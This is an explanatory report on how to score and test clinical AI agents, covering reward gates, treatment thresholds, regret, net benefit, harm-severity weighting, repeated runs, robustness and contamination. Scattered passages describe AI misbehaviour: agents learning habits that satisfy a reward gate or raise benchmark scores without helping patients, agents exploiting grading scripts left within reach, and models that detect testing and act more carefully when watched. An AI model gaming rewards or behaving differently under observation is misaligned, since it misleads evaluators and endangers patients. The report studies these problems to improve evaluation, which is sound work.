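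Several experiments compare hard gates with softer ones. In *H²R* (2026), a model being trained in mathematics gets credit for its working only if its final answer is correct. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes credit for one criterion depend on an earlier, related one, so credit for using evidence might depend on getting the facts right. Its softer version reduces the credit according to the probability that the earlier criterion was met. For the medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the hard version requires every criterion in a group to be met, and the softer one gives partial credit for each group.

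| Experiment and measure | Hard gate | Softer gate | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H²R*, accuracy in mathematics | 45.65% | 41.30% | 39.13% |
| Lv and colleagues, HealthBench score, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Lv and colleagues, HealthBench score, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 62.5 | 54.1 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, physicians' criteria, Qwen3-4B | 36.8 | 36.3 | 26.0 |

The hard gate scored highest in mathematics, but its lead may have been only two or three questions. All three percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 46, so the test may have had only 46 questions. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) also supports using a hard gate when training a model to write reusable problem-solving programs. Deducting 0.15 for each broken constraint, instead of rejecting the solution outright, lowered the average pass rate over three runs.

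For medical answers, the hard gate did worse than the softer one in Lv and colleagues' experiments and about as well as it in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Lv and colleagues argue that hard gates are brittle when the judge makes mistakes. This is plausible because a single wrong verdict from a model judge can remove all the credit behind a gate, whereas a program can usually check a mathematical answer reliably. But their results do not show that the softer gate made the answers safer, because HealthBench scores can rise while decisions get worse.

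If judge errors are the reason, developers should reserve hard gates for criteria that a program can check, such as whether the agent ordered a forbidden drug. Criteria that need a model judge could use a softer rule. For questions about images, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds some tolerance into the gate. An answer can only partly meet one essential criterion and still earn credit, but it gets zero if it only partly meets two or clearly fails one.

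The evidence doesn't show how HealthCraft's own gate would work in training. *CARE* (2026) uses the same basic form, multiplying the reward by zero if an answer violates any of its criteria against gaming the score. But none of the comparisons in the table involves an agent that changes a patient's record, and each uses its gate for a different purpose. Dent leaves the comparison of hard and soft gates on HealthCraft to future work.

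An agent rewarded only at the end can also learn a worse way of reaching its decisions, with or without a gate. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical model on three simulated tasks. In one, the agent could ask for findings about a patient with chest or abdominal pain before choosing an action. It lost 0.03 points for each question and earned points for its final action according to how well that action suited the patient's hidden condition.

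When the reward depended only on the final action and a penalty for asking questions, training often raised the average score even though the agent asked too few questions and failed in rare emergencies. For one patient with severe abdominal pain, the trained agent decided after requesting one finding, while the best strategy was to request four before starting emergency treatment.

Murphy and Saenz then gave extra credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition, which improved overall results on this task in three training runs. Only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the study is weak evidence of how often such an agent would miss an emergency. HealthCraft's gate would share a problem found in the study, because a zero at the end of a long attempt does not indicate which step the model should change.

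Dent plans to write about 1,000 training tasks and keep them separate from the evaluation tasks. This would stop an agent from scoring well by memorising cases. But an agent trained under the gate could still learn habits that satisfy it without helping patients, so the developer would also need to evaluate the agent with criteria not used in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the physicians' separate criteria revealed the damage while the HealthBench score was still rising.

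## Scoring a decision that weighs risks

A hard safety gate stops an agent from offsetting a dangerous order with points for good paperwork, but it helps less when every available action is dangerous. A blood thinner could kill the breathless emergency patient if the cause is a torn aorta, and withholding it could kill the patient if the cause is a clot in the lung. The doctor faces a risk trade-off, a choice between actions that could each help or harm. Doctors have had a mathematical method for such choices since the 1970s, and developers can use it to score an agent.

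### The treatment threshold

Take a simpler patient first, who may have a clot but certainly has no tear, and suppose that no further test is available. Let p be the probability of a clot, B the benefit of treating a patient who has one, and H the harm of treating a patient who does not. On average, treatment does more good than harm when

pB > (1 − p)H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the formula to a 1975 paper by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer.

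If the benefit is 20 points and the harm is 2, the threshold is 2/22, or about 9%, so a doctor should treat a patient with a 10% chance of a clot. Treating 100 such patients gains 20 points for each of the ten who have a clot and loses 2 for each of the 90 who don't, which is 200 points gained and 180 lost.

The threshold is low when the disease is dangerous and the treatment mild. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. Doctors want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before they start chemotherapy.

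### The chest-pain case in numbers

The emergency patient may have a clot, a tear or neither, so the calculation needs a third term. The values here are invented. Giving a blood thinner scores 20 points if the patient has a clot, −40 if they have a tear and −2 if they have neither. Withholding it scores 0.

Suppose the first patient has a 60% chance of a clot, a 2% chance of a tear and a 38% chance of neither. Treating at once is worth

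0.60 × 20 − 0.02 × 40 − 0.38 × 2 = 10.4

A second patient has pain that tears through to the back, and the chances are 10%, 20% and 70%. Treating at once is now worth

0.10 × 20 − 0.20 × 40 − 0.70 × 2 = −7.4

The second patient's chance of a clot is still above the simple 9% threshold, but the possible tear makes the expected harm of treatment greater than the expected benefit. With these values, a 20% chance of a tear raises the threshold for treating the clot to about 44%.

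The doctor could also order a scan first to settle the diagnosis, then give the drug only if the patient has a clot. If the result came instantly, scanning the first patient would be worth 0.60 × 20 = 12.0, which is 1.6 more than treating without a scan. That difference is the value of the information. Waiting reduces it because the clot does damage in the meantime. If a quick scan cuts the benefit of treatment from 20 to 19, scanning first is worth 11.4 and is still better, but if a slow scan cuts the benefit to 15, scanning first is worth 9.0 and the doctor should treat at once.

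| Situation | Treat at once | Scan first | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient, quick scan | 10.4 | 11.4 | 0 |
| First patient, slow scan | 10.4 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Second patient, quick scan | −7.4 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Second patient, slow scan | −7.4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned this balance into two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two thresholds, the doctor should test, and above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. For the simpler patient with no possible tear, suppose the scan does harm worth 0.5 points. The thresholds are then 2.6% and 50% with a quick scan, and 3.3% and 21% with a slow one, so when the scan is slow, the doctor should treat without waiting for it at a much lower probability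 of a clot.

HealthCraft's criterion against giving the blood thinner while a tear is possible produces the same verdicts in all four rows of the table. An agent that treats at once fails, and one that scans first or does nothing passes. The criterion steers the agent away from a worse choice in three rows, but penalises the best choice in the second. For the first patient, an agent that does nothing also passes, although that is by far the worst choice.

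A rule that forbids the drug at any chance of a tear, however small, makes sense only if the loss from giving the drug to a patient with a tear is unlimited. For the first patient with a slow scan, that loss would have to exceed 112 points instead of 40 before scanning first became the better plan. Some doctors may well hold that view, but the criterion does not show that anyone has made the judgement.

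### Loss against the best available action

The most direct way to score such a choice is to subtract its value from that of the best available action. Decision theorists call the difference regret. An agent that treats the first patient at once when a quick scan is available has a regret of 1.0, and one that does nothing has a regret of 11.4. Scoring by regret therefore counts immediate treatment as a small error and doing nothing as a serious one, whereas the criterion fails the agent that treats and passes the one that does nothing.

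A benchmark has to define the best action by what the agent could have known. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* defines it as the action with the lowest expected cost, where the cost of each outcome is weighted by its probability. *Beyond P-Values* (2026), which proposes regret as a measure for medical AI, instead compares the agent's action with the best action in hindsight.

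Suppose an agent sees 100 patients like the first one and treats each immediately because the scan is slow. Two have a tear and lose 40 points each, and 38 have neither condition and lose 2 each. The 60 with clots gain 5 points each by not waiting. Overall, the policy beats scanning first by 144 points, though a reviewer who saw only the two patients with tears would call it reckless.

Scoring with hindsight would rank the agents correctly over many ordinary patients, because perfect foresight would earn the same total whichever agent was tested. But benchmark patients are seldom ordinary. An author who uses one of Dent's look-alike pairs to test for a tear will naturally write a patient who has a tear. If graders then use the final diagnosis, withholding the drug always looks right, even if only one such patient in 50 would have a tear in a real hospital. The clinicians who set the probabilities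 should therefore see only what the agent saw, without the diagnosis.

Doctors may still disagree. If two doctors both put the first patient's chance of a clot at 60%, but one puts the chance of a tear at 2% and the other at 8%, the first doctor should treat at once and the second should wait for the slow scan. But the second doctor would lose only 0.8 points by treating at once. Regret is usually small where sensible people disagree, so a developer can treat differences of a point or two as ties.

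Scoring a decision by the agent's own probabilities would avoid the dispute, but it would not penalize an agent that confidently and wrongly ruled out a tear. It would still show whether an agent acts on what it believes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested this with general questions that a model could answer or decline. As the penalty for a wrong answer rose, the models kept answering when their stated confidence was too low to justify it, and their regret grew.

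### Whose values

The values are harder to settle than the probabilities, because patients want different things. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider whether someone who has had a clot should keep taking a blood thinner to prevent another. In the trial they use, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of 81%. They put the extra risk of bleeding at 4.8%.

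If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot exceeds 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, so their threshold is 0.3%. Others would accept no extra bleeding. Whether a patient with a 3% risk of another clot should take the drug therefore depends on the patient's values.

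A developer can state the patient's wishes in the task, which may leave one best action, or can accept any action that is best under some reasonable set of values. Some actions are still wrong under the second approach. For example, treating the second chest-pain patient at once would be worth only 0.6 even if the blood thinner did no harm to a patient with a tear, which is less than scanning first with either scan.

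Developers can also test whether an agent follows the values it is given. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this for emergency department referrals in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, then asked in a separate query whether to refer the patient. They compared the answers to estimate how many unnecessary referrals each model treated as equal to one missed emergency. For example, a model that refers every patient whose probability of needing emergency care is above one in 11 behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

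An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recognised only 48% of emergencies and referred about 10% of other patients unnecessarily. OpenAI reportedly built the service on GPT-5-mini. Yamin and colleagues found that all the models they tested, including GPT-5-mini, ranked patients well by urgency. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

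They attribute much of the product's failure to unstated priorities rather than poor medical knowledge. This is plausible, but they could not test the product, and its instructions are not public. The product missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict at the same rate of false alarms, so unstated priorities can't explain all of its failure.

Without instructions, the models' implied priorities varied widely. GPT-5.4 followed stated priorities closely, whereas Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction, but by less than instructed. Yamin and colleagues therefore recommend testing models across a range of priorities. A single test at the default setting can't distinguish a model that fails to recognise emergencies from one that recognises them but gives heavy weight to avoiding referrals.

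Weaker models may not follow the stated values at all. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four older open models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman was at high risk of diabetes. A model should say "high" more readily when told that missed cases are more serious, and less readily when told that false alarms are more serious. The answers shifted correctly in both directions for only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Those were the two largest models with the original wording, and both models failed with both paraphrases.

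Those models had to answer in a single word, without reasoning first, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. The test is easy to adapt and does not require agreement on exact values. A developer could run the first chest-pain case twice, changing only how long the scan takes, and check whether a longer wait makes the agent more willing to treat first.

### Net benefit over many patients

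Regret scores one decision at a time. To compare two agents over a whole group of patients, a developer can use decision curve analysis, which researchers introduced in 2006 to judge whether prediction models and diagnostic tests are worth using. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to working out a profit. The income is the patients with the disease whom the doctor treats, and the cost is the patients treated unnecessarily. The treatment threshold, t, sets the exchange rate:

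net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. A threshold of 10% means that missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, so nine false positives cancel one true positive.

Suppose 1,000 patients may have a clot, 100 of them have one, and none has a tear. Agent A treats more readily than agent B.

| Policy | Treated, with a clot | Treated, without a clot | Net benefit at a 2% threshold | Net benefit at a 9% threshold |
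|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 300 | 0.089 | 0.065 |
| Agent B | 80 | 50 | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

A net benefit of 0.065 is equivalent to treating 65 patients with clots out of the 1,000, and nobody else. Agent A is better at thresholds below about 5.7%, and agent B is better above that. Comparing the agents on accuracy alone would favour B (93% against 70%), even though patients who greatly fear a clot are better off with A. Vickers and colleagues advise choosing the option with the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences, but perhaps neither agent meets that condition here.

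The method can also subtract a penalty for testing. The developer asks how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case, if the test were perfect. If the answer is 50 scans to find one clot, the developer subtracts 1/50, or 0.02, from the net benefit of a policy that scans everyone.

Net benefit depends on the mix of patients, so a benchmark needs a realistic one. If half its patients have clots because its author chose interesting cases, an agent that treats everyone will look much better than it would on a ward. The formula also covers only one yes-or-no decision about one disease, so the chest-pain case would need another term for the tears.

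### Grading the severity of harm

Few developers could assign probabilities and values to everything an agent might do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used a simpler method in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of written medical advice. They asked physicians to weigh the benefit and harm of each possible action in advance.

The benchmark has 100 cases and ten variations of each. The team reconstructed the cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Language models generated thousands of tests, drugs, referrals and other actions, both good and bad, which the team condensed to 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm.

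If an action is rated 7 or higher, the doctor should take it, and leaving it out counts as harm by omission. If it is rated 3 or lower, recommending it counts as harm by commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 are uncertain. Errors are more severe the further the rating is from the middle, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for four actions, weighted 24, 8, 1 and 1. An agent that omits the two minor actions covers 32 of the 34 points (94%), while one that omits only the most important action covers 10 (29%). An unweighted checklist would give the second agent the higher score. The main score combines this coverage with a similar measure of how much of the agent's advice was appropriate.

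In the 2026 version, Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so inaction was not a safe default.

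These figures do not predict how many patients would be harmed. The strict grading model often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might supply anyway. Most cases were puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to emergencies.

The weights have a weaker basis than the ratings. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models stayed stable when they changed the weights slightly. That is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones or that any patient would agree. A hospital using the score to decide whether an agent is safe enough should look at the number of errors at each severity level.

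A benchmark should also score harm from omission and commission separately. *IatroBench* (2026) did this for six models, and all six did worse on omission. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. The comparison between models is somewhat suspect because the grader was a version of Claude Opus, which was also one of the models tested and had the lowest omission harm score.

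Physicians' ratings are expensive, and *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing them with a jury of language models. This would be much cheaper, but the jury's ratings would reflect the models' own unstated priorities, which Yamin and colleagues found to differ from model to model.

Physicians weigh the risks once for each case when they produce NOHARM's ratings. The model gives all its advice in one reply, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent would change its plan when a scan is delayed or a new symptom appears.

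### Gates for some acts and weights for the rest

Any score that weighs harms can let small successes offset a grave error. If a quick scan is available, an agent that gives the second chest-pain patient the drug immediately has a regret of 9.3. Another agent would have about the same total regret if it treated ten patients similar to the first slightly too early. The totals match even though the ten early treatments are close calls and the single error could kill a patient for very little expected gain.

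Dent is right that discharge letters and insurance checks can't compensate for a death, but that doesn't settle the choice between the risk of a clot and the risk of a tear, because either could kill the patient. A benchmark can account for both points by applying the gate only to acts that no reasonable probabilities or values would justify, and scoring other choices by regret.

Let R(a, q, v) be the regret of action a, given probabilities q and values v. A panel of clinicians and patients agrees on the probabilities and values it considers reasonable, and on a margin m for close calls. An action falls under the gate if

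R(a, q, v) > m for every reasonable q and v

With a margin of 2 points, the chest-pain case might divide as follows.

| What the agent does | How the benchmark scores it |
|---|---|
| Gives the blood thinner after a scan has shown a tear and no clot | Gate |
| Gives it without first asking about the pain or comparing blood pressure in both arms | Gate, unless the patient is collapsing |
| Gives it to the second patient before the scan | Gate, if the whole panel considers a tear likely enough |
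| Neither treats nor scans the first patient | Gate |
| Treats the first patient before a slow scan, or scans first | Regret |

Instead of banning the drug, the second row requires the agent to check for the danger. Those checks take a minute or two and can prevent a fatal mistake, so almost no set of values would justify skipping them. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues likewise treat recommending a treatment without checking for reasons not to give it as a failure of process safety. A state check can grade much of this from the log. The fourth row applies the gate to failures to act, because most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

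As with HealthCraft's gate, the developer should report breaches separately from the average, which here is the average regret of the remaining decisions.

Zhou and colleagues propose a rubric for written explanations that also puts safety ahead of points. An agent could still write a balanced explanation and place the wrong order, so their rubric would complement a score for the action itself.

If the panel accepts very unusual values as reasonable, almost nothing falls under the gate, but if it accepts only its own habits, the gate will again penalise sound decisions. Rating also takes a lot of labour. Wu and colleagues needed 12,747 ratings for 100 cases that each call for a single reply, and a case that lasts several hours has many more decisions, each of which depends on what the agent has already found.

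A developer can keep the cost down by choosing one or two moments in each task where risks compete and asking the panel only about those. The rest of the task can keep its fixed list, because checking whether an agent gave the 30 milliequivalents of potassium it was told to give doesn't require a panel.

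## Repeating and varying the runs

A single attempt does not show whether an agent would do the same thing again. Language models generate text partly at random, and a small early difference, such as which part of the record the agent searches first, can change the orders it places later. Developers therefore run each task several times. They should also vary the task's details, because records and instructions differ from patient to patient.

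### Three ways to count repeated attempts

Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, then

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt scores 80% on pass@1, 99.2% on pass@3 (at least one of three attempts succeeds) and 51.2% on pass^3 (all three succeed). As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, so scores on either metric are comparable only for the same k.

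Pass@1 suits an agent that places its own orders, because each patient gets one attempt. If the agent instead drafts several plans for a doctor who can reliably pick out the good one, pass@k is suitable. Pass@k would overstate the performance of an agent that acts alone, because a hospital can't go back and choose a better prescription once a nurse has given the drug.

Pass^k helps show whether failures are predictable. Suppose agent A solves half of all tasks every time and never solves the rest, while agent B solves every task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but A's pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts, is 50% and B's is 12.5%. A hospital could give A only the tasks it reliably solves, whereas B might fail at any task.

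| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Any of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, HealthCraft | 24.8% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4, HealthCraft | 12.6% | 24.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.5, PhysicianBench | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |

Dent compares the HealthCraft figures with a deployment threshold that related projects use, a pass^k of at least 95%. If all tasks were equally hard, an agent would have to succeed in 98.3% of single attempts to reach that threshold with k = 3.

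GPT-5.5's reported 57.4% understates the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts. PhysicianBench has 100 tasks, so that share should be a whole percentage. The formula that Liu and colleagues give would produce one, but their figure instead matches 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the share of a task's three attempts that succeeded. This counts a task solved once as only 0.7 of a task. Working backwards, GPT-5.5 solved 28 tasks three times, 21 twice, 13 once and 38 never. It therefore solved 62 at least once, and a doctor who always recognised the right draft could raise its success rate from 46% to 62%.

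### What the repeats reveal about the tasks

The same arithmetic, applied to Dent's percentages for HealthCraft, gives the number of the 195 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved three times, twice, once or never. If every task were equally hard, a pass@1 of 24.8% would produce very different counts.

| Successes in three attempts | Tasks expected if all were equally hard | Actual tasks |
|---|---|---|
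| None | 83 | 121 |
| One | 82 | 30 |
| Two | 27 | 17 |
| Three | 3 | 27 |

Claude's pass^3 was 13.8%, but it would have been 1.5% (0.248³) if every task were equally difficult for it. Its successes are therefore concentrated in some tasks, which makes it more like agent A than agent B. A developer would learn more from reading the 27 tasks it always solved and the 121 it never solved than from the average. About 32 of the 121 are multi-step workflows.

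Dent ran the models at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from their choice of words. Repeated runs vary less at that setting than in ordinary use, which may make the agent look more consistent than it is. Liu and colleagues kept each provider's default temperature.

### The newest scores

Newer models have replaced all three in the first table. Dent's full HealthCraft results cover only the two older models. However, *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that reruns medical benchmarks on current models, published new PhysicianBench scores in November.

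| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicianBench | 100 | Claude Fable 5.1, 62% | Claude Opus 5.5, 61%; Gemini 4 Argon, 59%; GPT-6 Astra, 46% |
| *HealthAgentBench* | 75 | Claude Opus 5.5, 57.3% | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50.7% each |
| *KlinikeBench* | 333 | Claude Opus 5, 29.4% | Claude Opus 5.5, 28.8%; GPT-6 Astra, 24.3% |

The best PhysicianBench score has risen by about 16 points since the spring. InclusionMed ran each task only once, so its scores do not show whether the newer models are also more consistent. It also repeated any run that a technical fault or the provider's safety filter stopped, although a blocked request would be a failure in a hospital. HealthAgentBench covers scans, tissue slides, data checks and predictive models. None of its task categories involves ordering treatment, so it provides little evidence about an agent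 that prescribes.

InclusionMed also reports the failure rates needed to test the earlier claim that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck in PhysicianBench. For its ten highest-ranked models, the median failure rate was 12.8% on reasoning criteria, 14.6% on documentation and 17.4% on carrying out actions. By that measure, current models are somewhat worse at carrying out actions, such as placing orders, than at clinical reasoning.

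### How much a score could move

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its designers could have written, and a different selection would change the score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95% of repeated studies.

Dent gives an interval of 21.5% to 28.4% for Claude's pass@1. The calculation treats all 585 attempts as independent, although they are three attempts at each of 195 tasks. If Claude has already failed a transfer task twice, a third failure adds little information. Counting only the 195 tasks widens the interval to roughly 19% to 31%, which slightly overstates the uncertainty because the repeats do add some information. Using the task counts above to adjust for the similarity between repeats gives about 20% to 30%. On this estimate, the 585 attempts provide about as much information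 as single attempts at 272 different tasks.

Even if Dent repeated the same 195 tasks endlessly, the margin of error would shrink only from about 5.1 points either way to 4.6. Running 585 different tasks once each would reduce it to 3.5. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on new tasks once there are enough repeats to measure consistency.

The spread between repeated runs measures consistency, but readers can easily mistake it for a margin of error. Liu and colleagues report GPT-5.5's score as 46.3% ± 1.2, where 1.2 is the standard deviation between three runs of the same 100 tasks. The margin of error for new tasks of the same kind is about 8 points either way. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 62% has an interval of about 52% to 71%, so its one-point lead over Opus 5.5 is very little evidence that it is better. The gap between the two leading models on KlinikeBench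 is also small, at two tasks.

These calculations assume that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of the work in question. They also leave out grader errors, as Dent acknowledges. More attempts don't reduce either problem, so an interval can be narrow and still be centred on the wrong value.

### What zero observed harms proves

An evaluation with no harmful errors sounds reassuring, as when a safety review of the MIRA system found none in 56 patients. To see what this establishes, suppose the true rate of harm is h. The chance of seeing none in n independent patients is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

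h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 56 patients, h is 5.2%. A system that harmed one patient in 20 would have about a 6% chance of harming none of the 56. Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives a quick approximation of h.

| Harm-free patients | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% |

The result also depends on the reviewers noticing every harm. If they caught only half, finding no harm in 56 cases would be compatible with a harm rate of about 10%.

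Three clean attempts at a single HealthCraft task are compatible with a breach rate of up to 63%. Three hundred clean attempts would lower that upper limit to 1%, but only for that one simulated patient. For rare and serious errors, a developer would do better to write many different cases that are likely to provoke the error, as Dent did with the restraint tasks. Those cases can reveal a dangerous tendency quickly, but they can't show how often it would harm ordinary patients.

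### Changing the case

Repeated attempts test whether an agent behaves consistently when nothing changes. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review, calls this consistency "reliability" and distinguishes it from robustness, the ability to keep performing well when the input or its context changes. A developer testing robustness needs some changes that should not affect the decision and others that should, and the potassium task can provide both kinds.

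| Change | What a sound agent does |
|---|---|
| The instruction uses different words | Places the same orders |
| The patient's ethnicity or insurer changes | Places the same orders |
| The potassium result is 3.0 instead of 3.2 | Prescribes 50 milliequivalents instead of 30 |
| The record contains no potassium result | Requests a sample and prescribes nothing until the result arrives |

An agent that always prescribes 30 would pass the first two tests and fail the others. It would get no credit if the benchmark required agents to pass every variant in a set. The set still counts as one task in calculating confidence intervals, however many variants the developer writes.

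The best-known recent tests of this kind use questions about medical images. *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications* appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Topol (2026) announced the study, named GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models tested, and concluded that they were not ready. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones had already replaced them when the study appeared.

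*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be an earlier version, gives detailed results for six models. One test used 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the picture and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the picture because it usually declined to answer, which was the right response but was scored as an error.

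The wrong options seem to have supplied some of the clues. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with irrelevant answers from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the picture fell to 20%. With the picture, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, since these answers were easy to rule out.

The results of shuffling the answer options are weaker evidence. After shuffling, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 5.7 points without the picture and rose by 4.6 points with it. Gu and colleagues attribute the fall to reliance on the options' positions and say the rise may be due to chance. With 175 questions, these changes amount to ten and eight answers, so chance could explain much of both.

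The most useful test for judging decisions changed 40 of the pictures so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues concede that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read, but a model that relied mainly on the picture should still have changed its answer more often.

Agents on a ward do not choose from five options, so these numbers do not apply to them. The method still applies if the changes resemble real problems, such as a missing result, an unfamiliar abbreviation or a late note. According to the review of robustness testing, test data often differ from routine records in structure and completeness.

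Scores can also depend on how a developer groups the work. HealthAgentBench posed the same 51 questions about health records in five separate tasks and again in one combined task. Claude Opus 5 answered 48 correctly in the separate tasks but only 27 in the combined one, where it left 24 calculations undone and filled in the most common answers from the training examples. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both times. Each model had only one attempt at each task, but a drop of 21 answers is hard to attribute to chance. Something similar could happen when a doctor gives an agent a long list of jobs.

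Changing a patient trait that has no medical bearing on the decision can reveal unfair treatment. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* includes bias among its tests of 16 models, most from 2024 and 2025, and uses AI agents to search for changes that make a model fail. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) uses matched patient charts to test agents that work in FHIR records, and reports effects that varied between models.

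Such tests need a control, which developers can get by running the agent repeatedly on identical charts. Suppose a developer makes 200 pairs of charts that differ only in the patient's ethnicity, and the agent's decision about whether to order a scan differs in 20 pairs. If its decision also differs in about 20 of 200 pairs of identical charts, the number of differences is not evidence of bias, but their direction could still be. It would look like chance if each ethnic group got the scan in 10 of the 20 differing pairs, but not if one group got it in 18.

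### Answers the model has seen before

A model may also score well because its training data included the questions. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* covers a dispute over another *Nature Medicine* paper, in which general models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat specialist medical tools on popular benchmarks. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the losing tools, objected that the benchmarks were unreliable, partly because of contamination. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the concern is reasonable. Gu and colleagues also note that many of the questions they used are available online.

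Keeping a test private does not always prevent a model from having seen its material. InclusionMed wrote a private diagnostic test with 312 cases but adapted them from case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published together with their diagnoses, so a model may have read the original reports. Dent and Liu and colleagues published their benchmarks in full, so others can check them, but later models can also be trained on them. Exposure could therefore explain part of the recent rise in PhysicianBench scores, though we can't tell from the scores alone whether it does.

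An agent can also find the correct answers during the test. HealthAgentBench keeps these and the grading code outside the agent's container, disguises patient identifiers and turns off web search. Its developers also read trajectories from trial runs to look for shortcuts, such as a grading script left where the agent could open it.

Training on similar tasks can raise a score without any leak. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model whose MedAgentBench score rose from 84.7% to 97.3% after its developers trained it on invented tasks with the same kinds of FHIR orders and fixed a fault in the test set-up. The original model often chose the right action but left out a required field or used a wrong code. The training probably taught a useful skill, since hospital software would reject those orders too, but the higher score is weak evidence that the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of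 task. The released version, which also had to do well on other benchmarks, scored 94.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7%, so MedAgentBench now barely separates the leading models.

Developers can check for memorised answers by changing a fact the answer depends on, as in the potassium task with a result of 3.0. They can also write cases from consultations held after the model's training ended. A much lower score on the new cases would suggest that the old score was inflated, as long as clinicians agree that the two sets are equally hard.

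A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would on a ward. It is unclear how often this happens with medical agents, but a simulated hospital contains many clues, such as tools that always respond instantly and records with only one interesting patient. A developer could run the same cases with and without these clues and compare how often the agent breaches the safety gate.

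## Testing judgement when the record does not settle the answer

Repeated and varied runs show how steadily an agent handles the facts it has, but it often has too few to settle the answer. Before the scan, for example, the breathless emergency patient's record does not settle whether the cause is a clot or a tear. A good doctor then picks the most useful thing to find out next, adjusts their view by the right amount once they know it, recognises when there is too little evidence to decide, and knows how sure they are.

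Developers need to test these abilities separately, because an agent can have some and lack others, and its final order does not show which.

### Choosing what to find out next

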